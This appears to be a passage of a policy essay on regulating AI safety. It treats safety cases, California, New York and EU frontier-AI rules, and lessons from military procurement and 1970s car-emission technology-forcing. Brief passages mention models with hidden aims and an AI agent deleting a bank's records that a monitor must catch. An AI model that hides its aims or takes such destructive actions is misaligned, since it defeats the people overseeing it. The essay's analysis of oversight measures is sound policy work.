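Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if powerful AI comes soon. This is plausible because current methods for finding hidden aims in a model are much too weak to show with high confidence that a very capable model has none. A company would probably have to delay its model while it developed better methods, and its competitors might not wait.

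According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Greenblatt also thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. His concern about people's judgement is reasonable, because employees whose job is to argue that a product is safe will tend to notice evidence that supports their case and may end up convincing themselves.

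Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering, want to keep safety cases but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the practice. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the danger throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

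They also find faults in the details. One published outline lists evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument linking the evidence to the claim. Another proposal would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases are supposed to change with the system. If developers drop the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries, they can't cite those industries' success as a reason to use safety cases for AI. The result may be "paper safety", where a document only serves to approve a decision that somebody has already made.

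Most of this criticism seems right, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Aerospace engineers can often predict how a design choice will affect safety, whereas AI developers learn much of what a model does by testing it after training. The emphasis on finished models results partly from immature methods, and better knowledge of safety engineering won't remove it entirely. Developers could still include the early decisions they understand, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

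Answering one of the two criticisms also makes the other harder to answer. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case includes evidence about risk gathered throughout development, so it already provides what he wants. But a case that covers the whole life of a model takes more work, so a company in a hurry is even less likely to finish one. If the law still requires a case before release, the reviewer will be under pressure to accept a weak one.

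The setter can make this less likely by asking for a stated level of confidence and a list of everything the company could not show. It could also pay an independent team to write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, as some AI researchers have proposed. Feakins and colleagues object that British safety authorities considered and rejected the idea, and that its inventors meant risk cases to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but the British authorities weren't dealing with reviewers who know so much less than the developer. A trial on one or two models would cost little compared with training them.

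A setter can combine these forms. For the company's agents, it could require the traffic cap as a method, the false alarm rate as an outcome, and regular hazard reviews as a procedure. It could also require a safety case covering theft of the weights, where the company's confidence depends on how all of these measures work together.

### What California, New York and the EU chose

California and New York chose to require procedures and publication. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, imposes four main duties on certain developers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). These developers must publish a framework for managing risk, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

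SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish the framework, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters, a Californian news site. It therefore covers both planning and implementation, as Coglianese and Lazer advise when a firm's interests differ from the public's. The bill also protects whistleblowers, which should make hazards harder to hide.

The law lets companies choose their own level of safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law requires more transparency about how companies define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that publishes a lax threshold and keeps to it could still comply. Publication may help anyway, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare the companies' choices. How useful the risk assessments are will depend on whether anyone in the Office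 of Emergency Services can judge their quality.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which set a level of safety, though in vague terms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, weakened developers' duties, and brought the text close to California's law.

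The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the whole article with a new one. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that its aim is more transparency. The same clause says that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but this expresses the legislature's intent and does not set a required level of safety. The duties the law imposes include having a framework and reviewing it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect in January 2027.

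New York can tighten its law later, because a new state office can make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). This could become the gradual move from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend, if the office hires people who can judge the developers' frameworks. But the federal government may prevent it. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

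The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a risk framework, assess each of their most capable models, and send a report to the EU's AI Office before release. These are procedures, though the report has to justify the company's decision and so resembles a safety case. The companies also commit to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves. The chapter comes closest to requiring a fixed level of safety in its rules on security. Each company must aim to protect against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale.

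The rest of what the code requires depends largely on the phrase "state of the art." The code calls for a state-of-the-art framework, and its glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. California's law sets a lower standard. It asks large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

Like any minimum based on current practice, both standards will rise as methods improve but may still fall well short of what is needed for safety. They are also hard to enforce while companies can disagree about what counts as state of the art. The AI Office could settle part of that disagreement by publishing a list, once or twice a year, of the safeguards it considers state of the art and the evidence for each.

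## Weighing credit for exceeding the minimum against schedule risk

A monitor that catches 95% of incidents and one that catches 99% both meet the buyer's requirement. If the better monitor costs more to build, most suppliers will build the cheaper one unless they gain something by exceeding the requirement. The buyer can offer credit for performance above the minimum, either as an advantage in the competition or as extra money in the contract. Credit encourages suppliers to aim higher, but also to promise performance they can't deliver in time. Defence buyers have seen both effects, and the records of their failed competitions are unusually detailed.

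### Grades, price adjustments and incentive payments

The least precise way to give credit is to have experts grade each proposal. In the US Air Force's 2007 contest for refuelling tankers, a "blue" grade meant that a proposal exceeded the minimum in a useful way and had no deficiencies, and "green" meant that it met the minimum. The evaluators also graded the risk of delay, extra cost and poor performance. With grades, experts can recognise a good idea that nobody thought to specify. But bidders have to guess how much a blue grade is worth, and the evaluators may decide what they value only after seeing the bids.

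A buyer can avoid this by publishing beforehand how much money each improvement is worth. When comparing bids, the buyer subtracts that amount from the price of any bidder offering the improvement, but still pays the winner the price it bid. The US Department of Defense calls its version the "value adjusted total evaluated price" method.

Take the agent monitor again, with invented prices. At the 95% minimum, it misses two of the company's 40 serious incidents a year. Suppose the company values each further incident caught at $500,000 and will use the monitor for three years. One bidder offers 95% for $5 million. Another offers 99% for $7 million, which would mean 0.4 missed incidents a year instead of two. The second bidder's credit is

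1.6 incidents × 3 years × $500,000 = $2.4 million,

so its adjusted price is $4.6 million and it wins. At the 99.9% objective the credit reaches its maximum of $2.94 million. A perfect monitor would be worth only $60,000 more than that, so the company loses very little by stopping there.

The method is useful partly because the figures are hard to choose. If the company can't say whether catching another incident is worth $50,000 or $5 million, it has no good basis for choosing between the two bids, and a colour grade would hide that.

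Both methods reward what a bidder proposes, while contract incentives reward what it delivers, because the payment depends on test results or the delivery date. The company could pay the second bidder $5 million for a monitor that meets the minimum, add $2 million once independent tests confirm a 99% detection rate, and deduct $100,000 for each week of delay. A bidder that doubts its own figure would have a reason to quote a lower one. But the bonus works only if somebody can finish the test. By the 3/n rule, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, or 30 weeks at ten trials a week.

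### When the Air Force gave credit beyond the objective

Buyers normally give no credit for performance beyond the objective, because they see nothing further worth paying for. Bidders rely on that limit when they decide what to build, as they did in the 2007 tanker contest.

GAO's *The Boeing Company* (2008), its decision on the losing bidder's protest, describes the rules for bidders. The Air Force wanted up to 179 tankers and had nine key performance parameters. Bidders had to meet every minimum threshold. They could earn credit for exceeding a threshold, up to the objective, but under the request for proposals anything beyond the objective would receive "no consideration". One threshold was a chart of how much fuel a tanker had to deliver at various distances, such as 94,000 pounds at 1,000 nautical miles. The objective was simply to exceed those amounts.

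Boeing offered a tanker based on its 767 airliner. Northrop Grumman, working with the parent company of Airbus, offered a larger one based on the A330. The two offers received the same colour grades, and the Air Force estimated their lifetime costs at $108.044 billion and $108.010 billion, a difference of 0.03%. Northrop won, in part because its aircraft exceeded the fuel chart by more than Boeing's did.

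Both aircraft had met the objective, so they should have received equal credit. The Air Force argued that more fuel should always have earned more credit because the objective had no upper figure. GAO rejected this because the restriction on credit was plain. The request also specified where bidders could earn open-ended credit, such as for minimums that had no objective.

Boeing said it would probably have proposed a tanker based on its larger 777 if it had known that the Air Force wanted one that could carry more fuel. This is a good reason to respect the limit even when evaluators really prefer the product that exceeds it. Suppliers choose their designs long before the evaluation, so if evaluators only discover then what they want, it is too late for the other bidders to offer it.

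The two sides were also arguing about different kinds of credit. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in April 2008 that an Air Force official had told Congress the rules were "very clear" that exceeding the threshold would earn extra credit. Boeing's head of tankers agreed with her, but he was complaining about credit for exceeding the objective.

Read literally, the Air Force's objective of "more than the minimum" gives a tanker full credit for one extra pound of fuel. If the Air Force wanted much more fuel, it could have avoided the dispute by naming an amount or leaving out the objective. An AI regulator that writes "safeguards should exceed the minimum level of robustness" would have the same problem.

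GAO found that the Air Force had also neglected its own priorities. Most of Boeing's main advantages in refuelling were on key performance parameters, which were supposed to count most, while most of Northrop's were on less important attributes. GAO found no record that the officials who chose the winner had taken this into account. The Air Force had asked bidders to satisfy as many optional items as possible, then gave Boeing no credit for satisfying far more of them than Northrop. Anyone who publishes a scheme for giving credit should therefore require evaluators to explain in writing how they applied it.

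GAO upheld the protest on these and several other grounds, although it rejected many of Boeing's complaints. The Pentagon first responded by reopening the bidding. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Revised KC-X Bidding Process Starts* describes the new language as giving extra consideration for exceeding the minimum but none for exceeding the objective, so the Pentagon kept the limit and tried to state it more clearly. It soon gave up on that attempt too and left the next one to the Obama administration.

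### How much to believe a promise

Evaluators comparing bids usually give credit for performance that bidders have promised but not yet delivered. A promise based on a method that has worked only in a laboratory deserves less credit than the same promise based on a tested product, particularly since the weapons programmes GAO reviewed tended to overrun much more when they began with immature technology.

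The simplest way to discount the credit is to multiply it by the chance that the bidder will earn it. Suppose the company thinks the second monitor has a 60% chance of reaching 99%, and will otherwise just meet the minimum. Its credit falls from $2.4 million to $1.44 million and its adjusted price rises to $5.56 million, so the $5 million monitor wins. This calculation covers only the risk of weaker performance. If the monitor might also arrive late, the company has to subtract the cost of being unprotected in the meantime from the credit.

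The Air Force used a more elaborate discount in 2007. It assessed the maturity of the technology, put a money value on technical, cost and schedule risks, and included that value in each aircraft's estimated lifetime cost. GAO found that the Air Force had been too trusting in one case and had penalised a bidder without good grounds in another.

The tanker had to be able to refuel all the Air Force's current tanker-compatible planes using existing procedures, which sometimes require a tanker to speed up and overtake a plane that has flown past it. The top speed Northrop stated for its tanker was too low to do this with some fighters. Northrop first suggested that the Air Force change its procedures, then argued that the request set no such speed, and finally proposed a technical solution, which the Air Force accepted. GAO found no evidence that the evaluators had understood this solution or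 had a reasonable basis for believing it. Being able to refuel all these planes was a minimum requirement, so a tanker that couldn't do it should have been ineligible for the contract.

Boeing had the opposite problem. The Air Force thought the company had not properly explained some of its engineering costs, so it increased those costs to allow for risk without first finding that Boeing's figure was too low. It based part of the increase on a simulation of cost growth across entire weapons programmes. GAO saw no sign that the simulation was a reliable guide to the engineering costs in question.

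Evaluators of AI safeguards could easily make the same mistake, since there are few comparable projects and an average from another industry helps only if the work is similar. They would do better to ask for the method's readiness level, tests of the nearest existing version, and the developer's record of meeting deadlines. Where that evidence is thin, the buyer can avoid much of the guesswork by paying for the extra performance after a test confirms it.

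### Counting extras only when prices are close

The Pentagon's next tanker contest left much less room for judgement. Gertler's (2010) report for Congress, *Air Force KC-X Tanker Aircraft Program*, notes that only about 37 of the earlier contest's 808 requirements were mandatory. The draft rules of September 2009 had 373 mandatory requirements and 93 optional ones. The final request dropped one mandatory item, a landing system. Lynn, Donley and Carter's *Moving Forward*, the slides officials used to present the request in February 2010, gives the totals as 372 and 93.

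The Air Force would choose the winner in five steps:

1. Reject any aircraft that fails even one of the 372 mandatory requirements.
2. Ask each remaining bidder for a price.
3. Adjust the prices for wartime effectiveness, fuel use over 40 years, and the cost of altering hangars and runways.
4. If the adjusted prices differ by more than 1%, choose the lower.
5. If they are within 1%, count the points that each aircraft earns on the 93 optional items. A lead of more than one point wins, and otherwise the lower price does.

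To compare wartime effectiveness, evaluators used a computer model of several major wars at once to calculate how many of each bidder's tankers the Air Force would need, then converted the difference into dollars. A larger tanker could still earn credit this way, but only if its size made it more useful in the model.

Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said the Air Force would pay "a little bit more for a little bit more", up to 1%. On a programme worth roughly $35 billion, that is about $350 million, or an average of less than $4 million per optional item. This rule gives points a sharp cut-off. An aircraft that costs 0.9% more can win with a two-point lead, but one that costs 1.1% more loses even with a 50-point lead. Price adjustments avoid this because each improvement adds its own amount of credit. However, the cut-off limits how much a buyer can overpay for extras that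 may never arrive.

Northrop complained that the draft rules clearly favoured a smaller aircraft, and it withdrew in March 2010. Airbus's parent company later bid without it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tanker Answer* confirms that the Air Force was to consider the 93 optional items only if the two bids were within 1% of each other. Boeing won in 2011 with an adjusted price more than 1% lower, so the optional items never counted.

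So many mandatory requirements were tolerable because the bidders were adapting airliners already in service. Carter pointed out that this was "not the Manhattan Project". With immature methods, such a long list would make it very unlikely that everything was ready on time. Even the first of these tankers, which the Pentagon in 2010 expected in 2015, didn't reach the Air Force until January 2019.

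Lynn and colleagues report that the development contract split the financial risk 60/40 between the government and the company, with a ceiling of 125%. If development cost $100 million more than the target, the government would pay $60 million of the excess and the company $40 million. Once the total reached the ceiling, the company would pay all further costs. This protected taxpayers from most of the cost of a large overrun, but it did not get the tankers to the Air Force any sooner.

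A smaller change to the rules also matters for anyone who gives credit for promised performance. The draft would have penalized the winner if its aircraft used more fuel than claimed, but the final request replaced the penalty with a bonus for using less than claimed. According to Gertler, the adjusted price included fuel use, so a low claim helped a bidder to win. A bonus discourages optimistic claims less than a penalty does, because a bidder may happily give up the bonus to win a $35 billion contract.

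### The Bradley replacement

The US Army had already cancelled two attempts to replace the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that has carried infantry since 1981. A 2010 review of the second attempt found too many immature technologies and too many requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Program* (2020) describes the third attempt.

The original plan was to equip the first unit by 2032, but in 2018 the Secretary of the Army wanted to go faster, and the target became 2026. To save time, companies would fit new sensors to an existing vehicle. The request for proposals, issued in March 2019, set a minimum of a 30 mm cannon and a second-generation infrared sensor, and an objective of a 50 mm cannon and a third-generation sensor.

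So far this was a reasonable use of two levels, but the Army also set about 100 mandatory requirements, including that two vehicles fit inside one C-17 transport plane. Companies warned that they would struggle to meet them all in the 15 months allowed. BAE Systems dropped out in June. A team led by Raytheon and Rheinmetall couldn't get its prototype from Germany to the Army by the 1 October deadline and asked for four more weeks. The Army's procurement office was reportedly willing to agree, but Army Futures Command, which was responsible for the requirements, refused. That left General Dynamics as the only bidder.

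The Army cancelled the contest in January 2020. Its acquisition chief blamed "a combination of requirements and schedule" (U.S. Army, *Army decides to cancel current OMFV solicitation*). Senior officers said that the companies' failure to deliver had surprised them, but Roque's *Industry warned US Army officials it couldn't meet OMFV requirements* reports that the companies had questioned the requirements and the timetable several times. A company that admits it can't meet the deadline may lose to one that says it can, so buyers should take such warnings seriously.

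The larger cannon was only an objective, so it did not have to delay anyone. But the Army had fixed both the date and a long list of minimums, which left companies very little to trade. Being allowed to offer a smaller gun doesn't help a company that can't get its vehicle across the Atlantic by October. The setter needs fewer minimums if the date can't move or, if all the minimums are essential, a date that depends on when suppliers can meet them.

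*OMFV adopts new path forward from lessons learned* (Kimmons, 2020) puts the unrecoverable cost of the cancelled contest at about $23 million. One general said the Army had "learned early and inexpensively", which is fair given the billions it had spent on earlier attempts. The Army replaced its fixed requirements with nine broad characteristics, such as mobility and survivability, and planned to refine them with companies and soldiers. It also dropped the 2026 date and promised a way to add useful but immature technologies later.

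The new approach has produced prototypes but has not been quick. Feickert and Holcombe, in *The U.S. Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle*, expect the Army to choose between two companies in mid-2027. General Dynamics expects a decision that spring, according to Defense Daily's *GD To Deliver All XM30 Prototypes By Late November*. Either way, the Army will choose a design after the date when it once hoped to have the vehicle in service. It can keep using upgraded Bradleys until then, but an AI developer with no safeguard yet has no substitute to use in the meantime.

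### Three plans for the same safeguard

Suppose that a developer wants to run an AI system over the next 24 months. Without a safeguard, the expected harm is 10 units a month. A safeguard at the minimum threshold reduces it to 2, and one at the objective reduces it to 0.5. The units and all the figures are invented. The developer can choose one of three plans:

- Plan A delivers the minimum at month 3.
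- Plan B skips the minimum and delivers the objective at month 3 or month 12, with an equal chance of each.
- Plan C delivers the minimum at month 3 and the objective at month 12.

If the system runs while the developer works on the safeguard, Plan A leads to three unprotected months and 21 months at the minimum:

3 × 10 + 21 × 2 = 72.

Plan B leads to 40.5 units of harm if the safeguard is on time (3 × 10 + 21 × 0.5) and 126 if it is late (12 × 10 + 12 × 0.5), which gives an average of 83.25. Plan C leads to

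3 × 10 + 9 × 2 + 12 × 0.5 = 54.

The developer might instead hold back the system until its first safeguard is ready. The system then causes no harm during the wait, but people lose an amount c for each month without it, measured in the same units as the harm.

| Plan | Expected total if the system runs meanwhile | Expected total if release waits |
|---|---|---|
| A: minimum only | 72 | 3c + 42 |
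| B: objective only | 83.25 | 7.5c + 8.25 |
| C: minimum, then objective | 54 | 3c + 24 |

When the system runs while the safeguard is still being developed, Plan B does worse than Plan A despite its better safeguard. If p is the chance that Plan B is on time, its expected harm is 126 − 85.5p, which is below Plan A's 72 only if p exceeds 63% and below Plan C's only if p exceeds 84%. A month without a safeguard causes 8 more units of harm than a month at the minimum, while a month at the objective causes only 1.5 fewer. One month of delay therefore cancels the benefit of more than five months at the objective. Even with a guaranteed delivery date, Plan B would cause more harm than Plan A if the objective arrived more than about 3.3 months later than the minimum.

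A buyer could also use these numbers to match the developer's contract incentives to the harm, paying 1.5 units for each month at the objective and deducting 8 for each month with no safeguard in place. If the deduction is too small, the developer will hold back a usable safeguard while improving it, and if it is too large, the developer will deliver the minimum and stop.

If release is delayed, the best plan depends on c, the loss from each month of waiting. Plan B has the lowest total when c is below 3.5, because waiting then does little harm and the system never has to run with only the minimum. Above 3.5, Plan C is best. At c = 10, the totals are the same as if the system had run unprotected, since a month of waiting then does as much harm as it prevents. A developer will count its own lost revenue in c, but the setter should count the loss to the public. If customers can easily use a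 rival's system, the developer may lose a lot while the public loses quite little.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Harm builds up at a steady rate, and harm in the first month matters as much as harm in the last.
- The safeguards perform as promised.
- The minimum safeguard is certain to be ready at month 3.
- In Plan C, work on the minimum doesn't delay the objective.
- The safeguards cost about the same to develop under each plan.

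The fourth assumption is doubtful if the same engineers have to do both jobs. If this delays the objective in Plan C to month 18 and the system runs in the meantime, the total harm rises to 63, which is still the lowest of the three plans. A more serious risk is that the developer loses interest after meeting the minimum and never delivers the objective, which would turn Plan C into Plan A. The setter can hold back part of the payment, or limit how widely the developer may offer the system, until the better safeguard is ready.

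The result also depends on how much harm an unprotected system would do, which is perhaps the hardest figure to estimate for AI. If it were 4 units a month instead of 10, Plan B would cause 54 units of harm when late, the same as Plan A, and less when on time. The setter should try several plausible values before choosing a plan. If the harm includes a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe, minimising the average harm may also be the wrong goal, and it would be reasonable to give more weight to Plan B's bad outcome.

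If developers receive credit for what they promise and can run their systems before any safeguard is in place, a developer could announce Plan B, be praised for aiming at the objective, and run the system unprotected for up to a year. The setter can prevent this by giving no credit for the objective until the minimum safeguard is in place.

### Ratings, contracts and legal protection for AI developers

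AI developers can earn credit for safety from public ratings, but these ratings largely measure what developers promise to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk. Their 65 weighted criteria are based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and how it makes decisions about them.

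Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest for governance, at 75% against 20%. For risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. The gap may be smaller there because methods of analysing AI risk are still immature, whereas companies can borrow governance practices from other industries.

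Companies score higher in the study when their commitments are specific. In many policies, companies say they "may consider" a measure or will take it "as appropriate", and commit to developing safeguards without saying what they will be. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment, so it is reasonable to give credit for a clear one. Clear commitments also make it easier to notice when a company weakens its policy, as some have done.

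Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not reflect what the company does, and that they score the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company that promised to meet the objective but had implemented nothing could outscore one with a working safeguard and a less ambitious policy. They also argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against claims that the measure is impractical. This argument is convincing for appointing a risk officer, which any company can do, but much less so for immature technical methods. Even Anthropic, the top scorer, came to doubt that it could carry out some of its planned measures alone.

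The raters could add a second score that records, for every commitment that has fallen due, whether an outsider has confirmed that the company kept it. Companies with bold policies would then score lower if they missed their own deadlines, and those that quietly do more than they promised would get some recognition.

California's SB 53 gives companies a reason not to seek a high rating, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A precise commitment earns rating points but also makes a violation easier to show. A company that doubts it can meet an ambitious deadline may therefore be safer with a vague policy and a low score. A regulator could reduce this problem by fining companies less for missing an objective than for falling below the minimum.

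Procurement can reward results more directly. A government department or bank that buys an AI system could publish a price credit for better safeguards and pay it only after an independent test. This is probably the easiest way to use the defence methods in AI, but it has two limits. First, customers mainly pay to protect themselves, so a bank has more reason to pay for a monitor that stops an agent from deleting its records than for a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon. Second, although governments can include harm to the public when they set the credit, a $10 million contract is unlikely to persuade a company to delay a model that earns billions.

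Legal protection could be worth far more. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, giving those developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Because certification comes before any harm, it could reward a developer for promises alone if the certifier only reads its plans. The protection would depend much more on results if the certifier tested each new model and its safeguards, and withdrew the certificate when they failed.

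This kind of protection also weakens an existing incentive based on results. Without the protection, a developer whose safeguard fails may have to compensate the people harmed, however good its plans looked. That threat is weakest for the largest disasters, where the damages could exceed everything the company owns, so there is a case for adding certification. The case for letting a certified developer pay less for smaller harms is weaker, because courts can already handle those. Certification is also all or nothing, so a developer that has met the certifier's minimum gets no further benefit from reaching the objective. To reward developers that reach it, a legislature could reserve the protection for those whose safeguards have met the objective in independent tests, and let it lapse whenever they release a model on which nobody has repeated those tests.

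## Setting legal deadlines for methods that do not exist yet

Ratings, price credits and legal protection all leave developers free to decide that a better safeguard isn't worth the trouble. A legislature can remove that choice by requiring an industry to reach a certain level of safety by a certain date. Such a rule is called technology-forcing if no existing method can meet it when lawmakers write it.

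A technology-forcing rule needs a required level of performance, a date, a penalty for missing the date, and a way to grant more time if the date was too optimistic. The possibility of an extension weakens the penalty. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $200 million to develop, and the penalty for not having it is $1 billion. Developing it saves the company money only if the chance of paying the penalty without it is above 20%. A company that expects its competitors to miss the date too, and the regulator to give everyone an extension, will think the chance is much lower.

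When regulators set such deadlines, an early version of the technology usually exists. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Research Council, 2006) uses the term "technology-forcing" for standards that rely on technologies that have worked in an experiment or pilot but are not ready for wide commercial use. That corresponds roughly to technology readiness levels 4 to 6. The report covers car exhaust, the best-known case of technology-forcing.

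### The American car standards of 1970

Catalytic converters turn pollutants in hot exhaust into harmless gases. Industry used them on other machines in the 1950s. In 1957 the carmakers' researchers called them the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, a main ingredient of smog, but the carmakers did not install them in their cars.

*Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes how carmakers responded when California pressed them to install exhaust controls. In March 1964 they told the state they could not do so before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them converters from independent suppliers, and under state law this made controls compulsory within about a year. In August the carmakers announced they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models after all. This episode is a reason to be cautious about relying on an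 industry's forecast of what it can do.

In December 1970, Congress required new cars, starting with the 1975 models, to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by a similar proportion a year later. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The fine was up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, which was more than most cars cost. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, accepted that Congress might be asking companies for "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

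The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could give a carmaker one extra year only if the delay was essential to the public interest and the company had made every good-faith effort to comply. The company also had to show that the technology was not available, and a National Academy of Sciences study must not have indicated otherwise.

Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could stop car production. In 1972 five companies applied for the extra year, saying that nobody could mass-produce the technology in time. Engelhard, a maker of catalysts, replied that its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles on the road and should last for 50,000. Ford pointed out that Engelhard had used unleaded petrol, which drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Lead poisons the catalyst, so the converter worked only with a fuel that neither company could supply to drivers. EPA addressed this in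 December 1972 by requiring fuel companies to make almost lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974.

EPA first refused the extra year, lost in court, and then granted it in April 1973, with interim limits looser than the 90% cuts but stricter than the 1974 limits. Time reported that the head of General Motors was "dismayed" by even these limits, and Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to get them softened. EPA and Congress then put off the full cuts several more times, partly because of the oil crisis and fear that converters would emit sulphuric acid.

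| Pollutant | Original limit, in grams per mile | Original model year | Model year when the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, in stages |

Converters arrived much sooner than the full cuts. According to the National Research Council, no new car had one in 1974, but about 81% of 1975 models did. The interim limits were therefore enough to change what companies built. They set a minimum that most companies could just reach, while the 90% cuts remained a goal whose deadline kept being pushed back.

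Controlling nitrogen oxides required another invention, the three-way converter, which removes all three pollutants if a sensor keeps the air-fuel mixture almost exactly right. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called it "a theoretical possibility". The following year a Volvo with one met the original 1976 limits, and by 1981 most new cars used this or a similar system. Dexter credits suppliers and foreign carmakers with much of the progress. Volvo and Saab were losing American sales because of rising costs in Sweden, and they hoped better technology would win customers back.

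The law also left companies free to choose a method. In his column *I Think I Can’t, I Think I Can’t…*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reports that Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, had already met the 1975 limits in EPA's tests. Honda did it with a redesigned engine and no converter. But a close deadline can narrow this freedom. According to an account in the Congressional Record for 1975, a study by three universities recommended delay because companies rushing to meet the date would be locked into the converter and have little money left for other engines. The account also gives the opposing argument that only mandatory standards had ever got carmakers to work on new technology.

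The companies did not all take the threat equally seriously. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008) report that General Motors and Ford spent heavily on research. They cite a suggestion by Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law. Gerard and Lave (2007) later compared EPA's plan with a 1969 plan to require airbags, in *Experiments in technology forcing*. They conclude that EPA did force the industry to act, and that the airbag plan had a very different result. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. Both plans applied to the same companies at about the same time, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two agencies carried them out.

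### A forecast that failed in court

Although Congress did not have to prove that the 90% cuts were feasible, EPA had to justify its refusal to give more time. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. examined EPA's reasons closely in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), and the decision is still a useful guide to how forecasts can go wrong.

EPA had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and no car with a complete control system had run for 50,000 miles. The agency therefore estimated what the cars would emit later in life:

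emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

A factor of 2 means emissions double as the car ages. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. EPA used factors below 1 for hydrocarbons, so its forecast had cars getting cleaner with age, and it never properly explained why. The choice of factor decided the result. EPA estimated that one Chrysler emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile after 4,000 miles. At 50,000 miles, it would emit 0.18 grams under EPA's factor of 0.67 and pass easily, but 0.68 grams under the Academy's factor and fail.

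The judges found other weaknesses. EPA had left out some of the Chrysler's high readings because it blamed them on faults outside the converter, although customers' cars would have faults too. General Motors had tested few converters of the preferred type, so EPA took the emissions of General Motors cars without converters and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on them. The forecast for the three largest companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. EPA gave no margin of error, while the Academy put the uncertainty in the companies' data alone at 20% to 30%.

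The court divided the burden of proof. Carmakers had to produce test results showing that they could not comply, which they did. EPA could still reject their applications based on a forecast, but it had to show that its forecasting method was reliable. The judges accepted that EPA could count on improvements that engineers would make before production began, but they objected to "crystal ball" predictions.

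The court also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. If EPA granted an extra year that the companies didn't need, the air would be only slightly dirtier, because the 1974 models were already much cleaner than older cars. If it refused a year that they did need, it would have to relax the limits at the last minute or shut down an industry that supported about one job in seven. An EPA official had argued that refusing was the safer mistake because the agency could correct it later. The court replied that a late correction would hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead. Ford would already have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that drove less well, while its rivals sold cars built to the relaxed limit.

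This reasoning was sound for a one-year delay in cleaning up exhaust, but it could lead to the opposite result for AI. If an extra year without a safeguard carried a real chance of mass casualties, unnecessary delay would be the worse mistake, and a court applying the same reasoning could accept a weaker forecast from the regulator.

Judge David Bazelon agreed that EPA had to reconsider but thought judges were unfit to assess deterioration factors. He would have required EPA to let opponents question its methods before it decided. For AI, this is probably a better safeguard than having judges assess the methods themselves, because rival experts are better able than most judges to assess a forecast about monitoring software.

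### A forecast that survived

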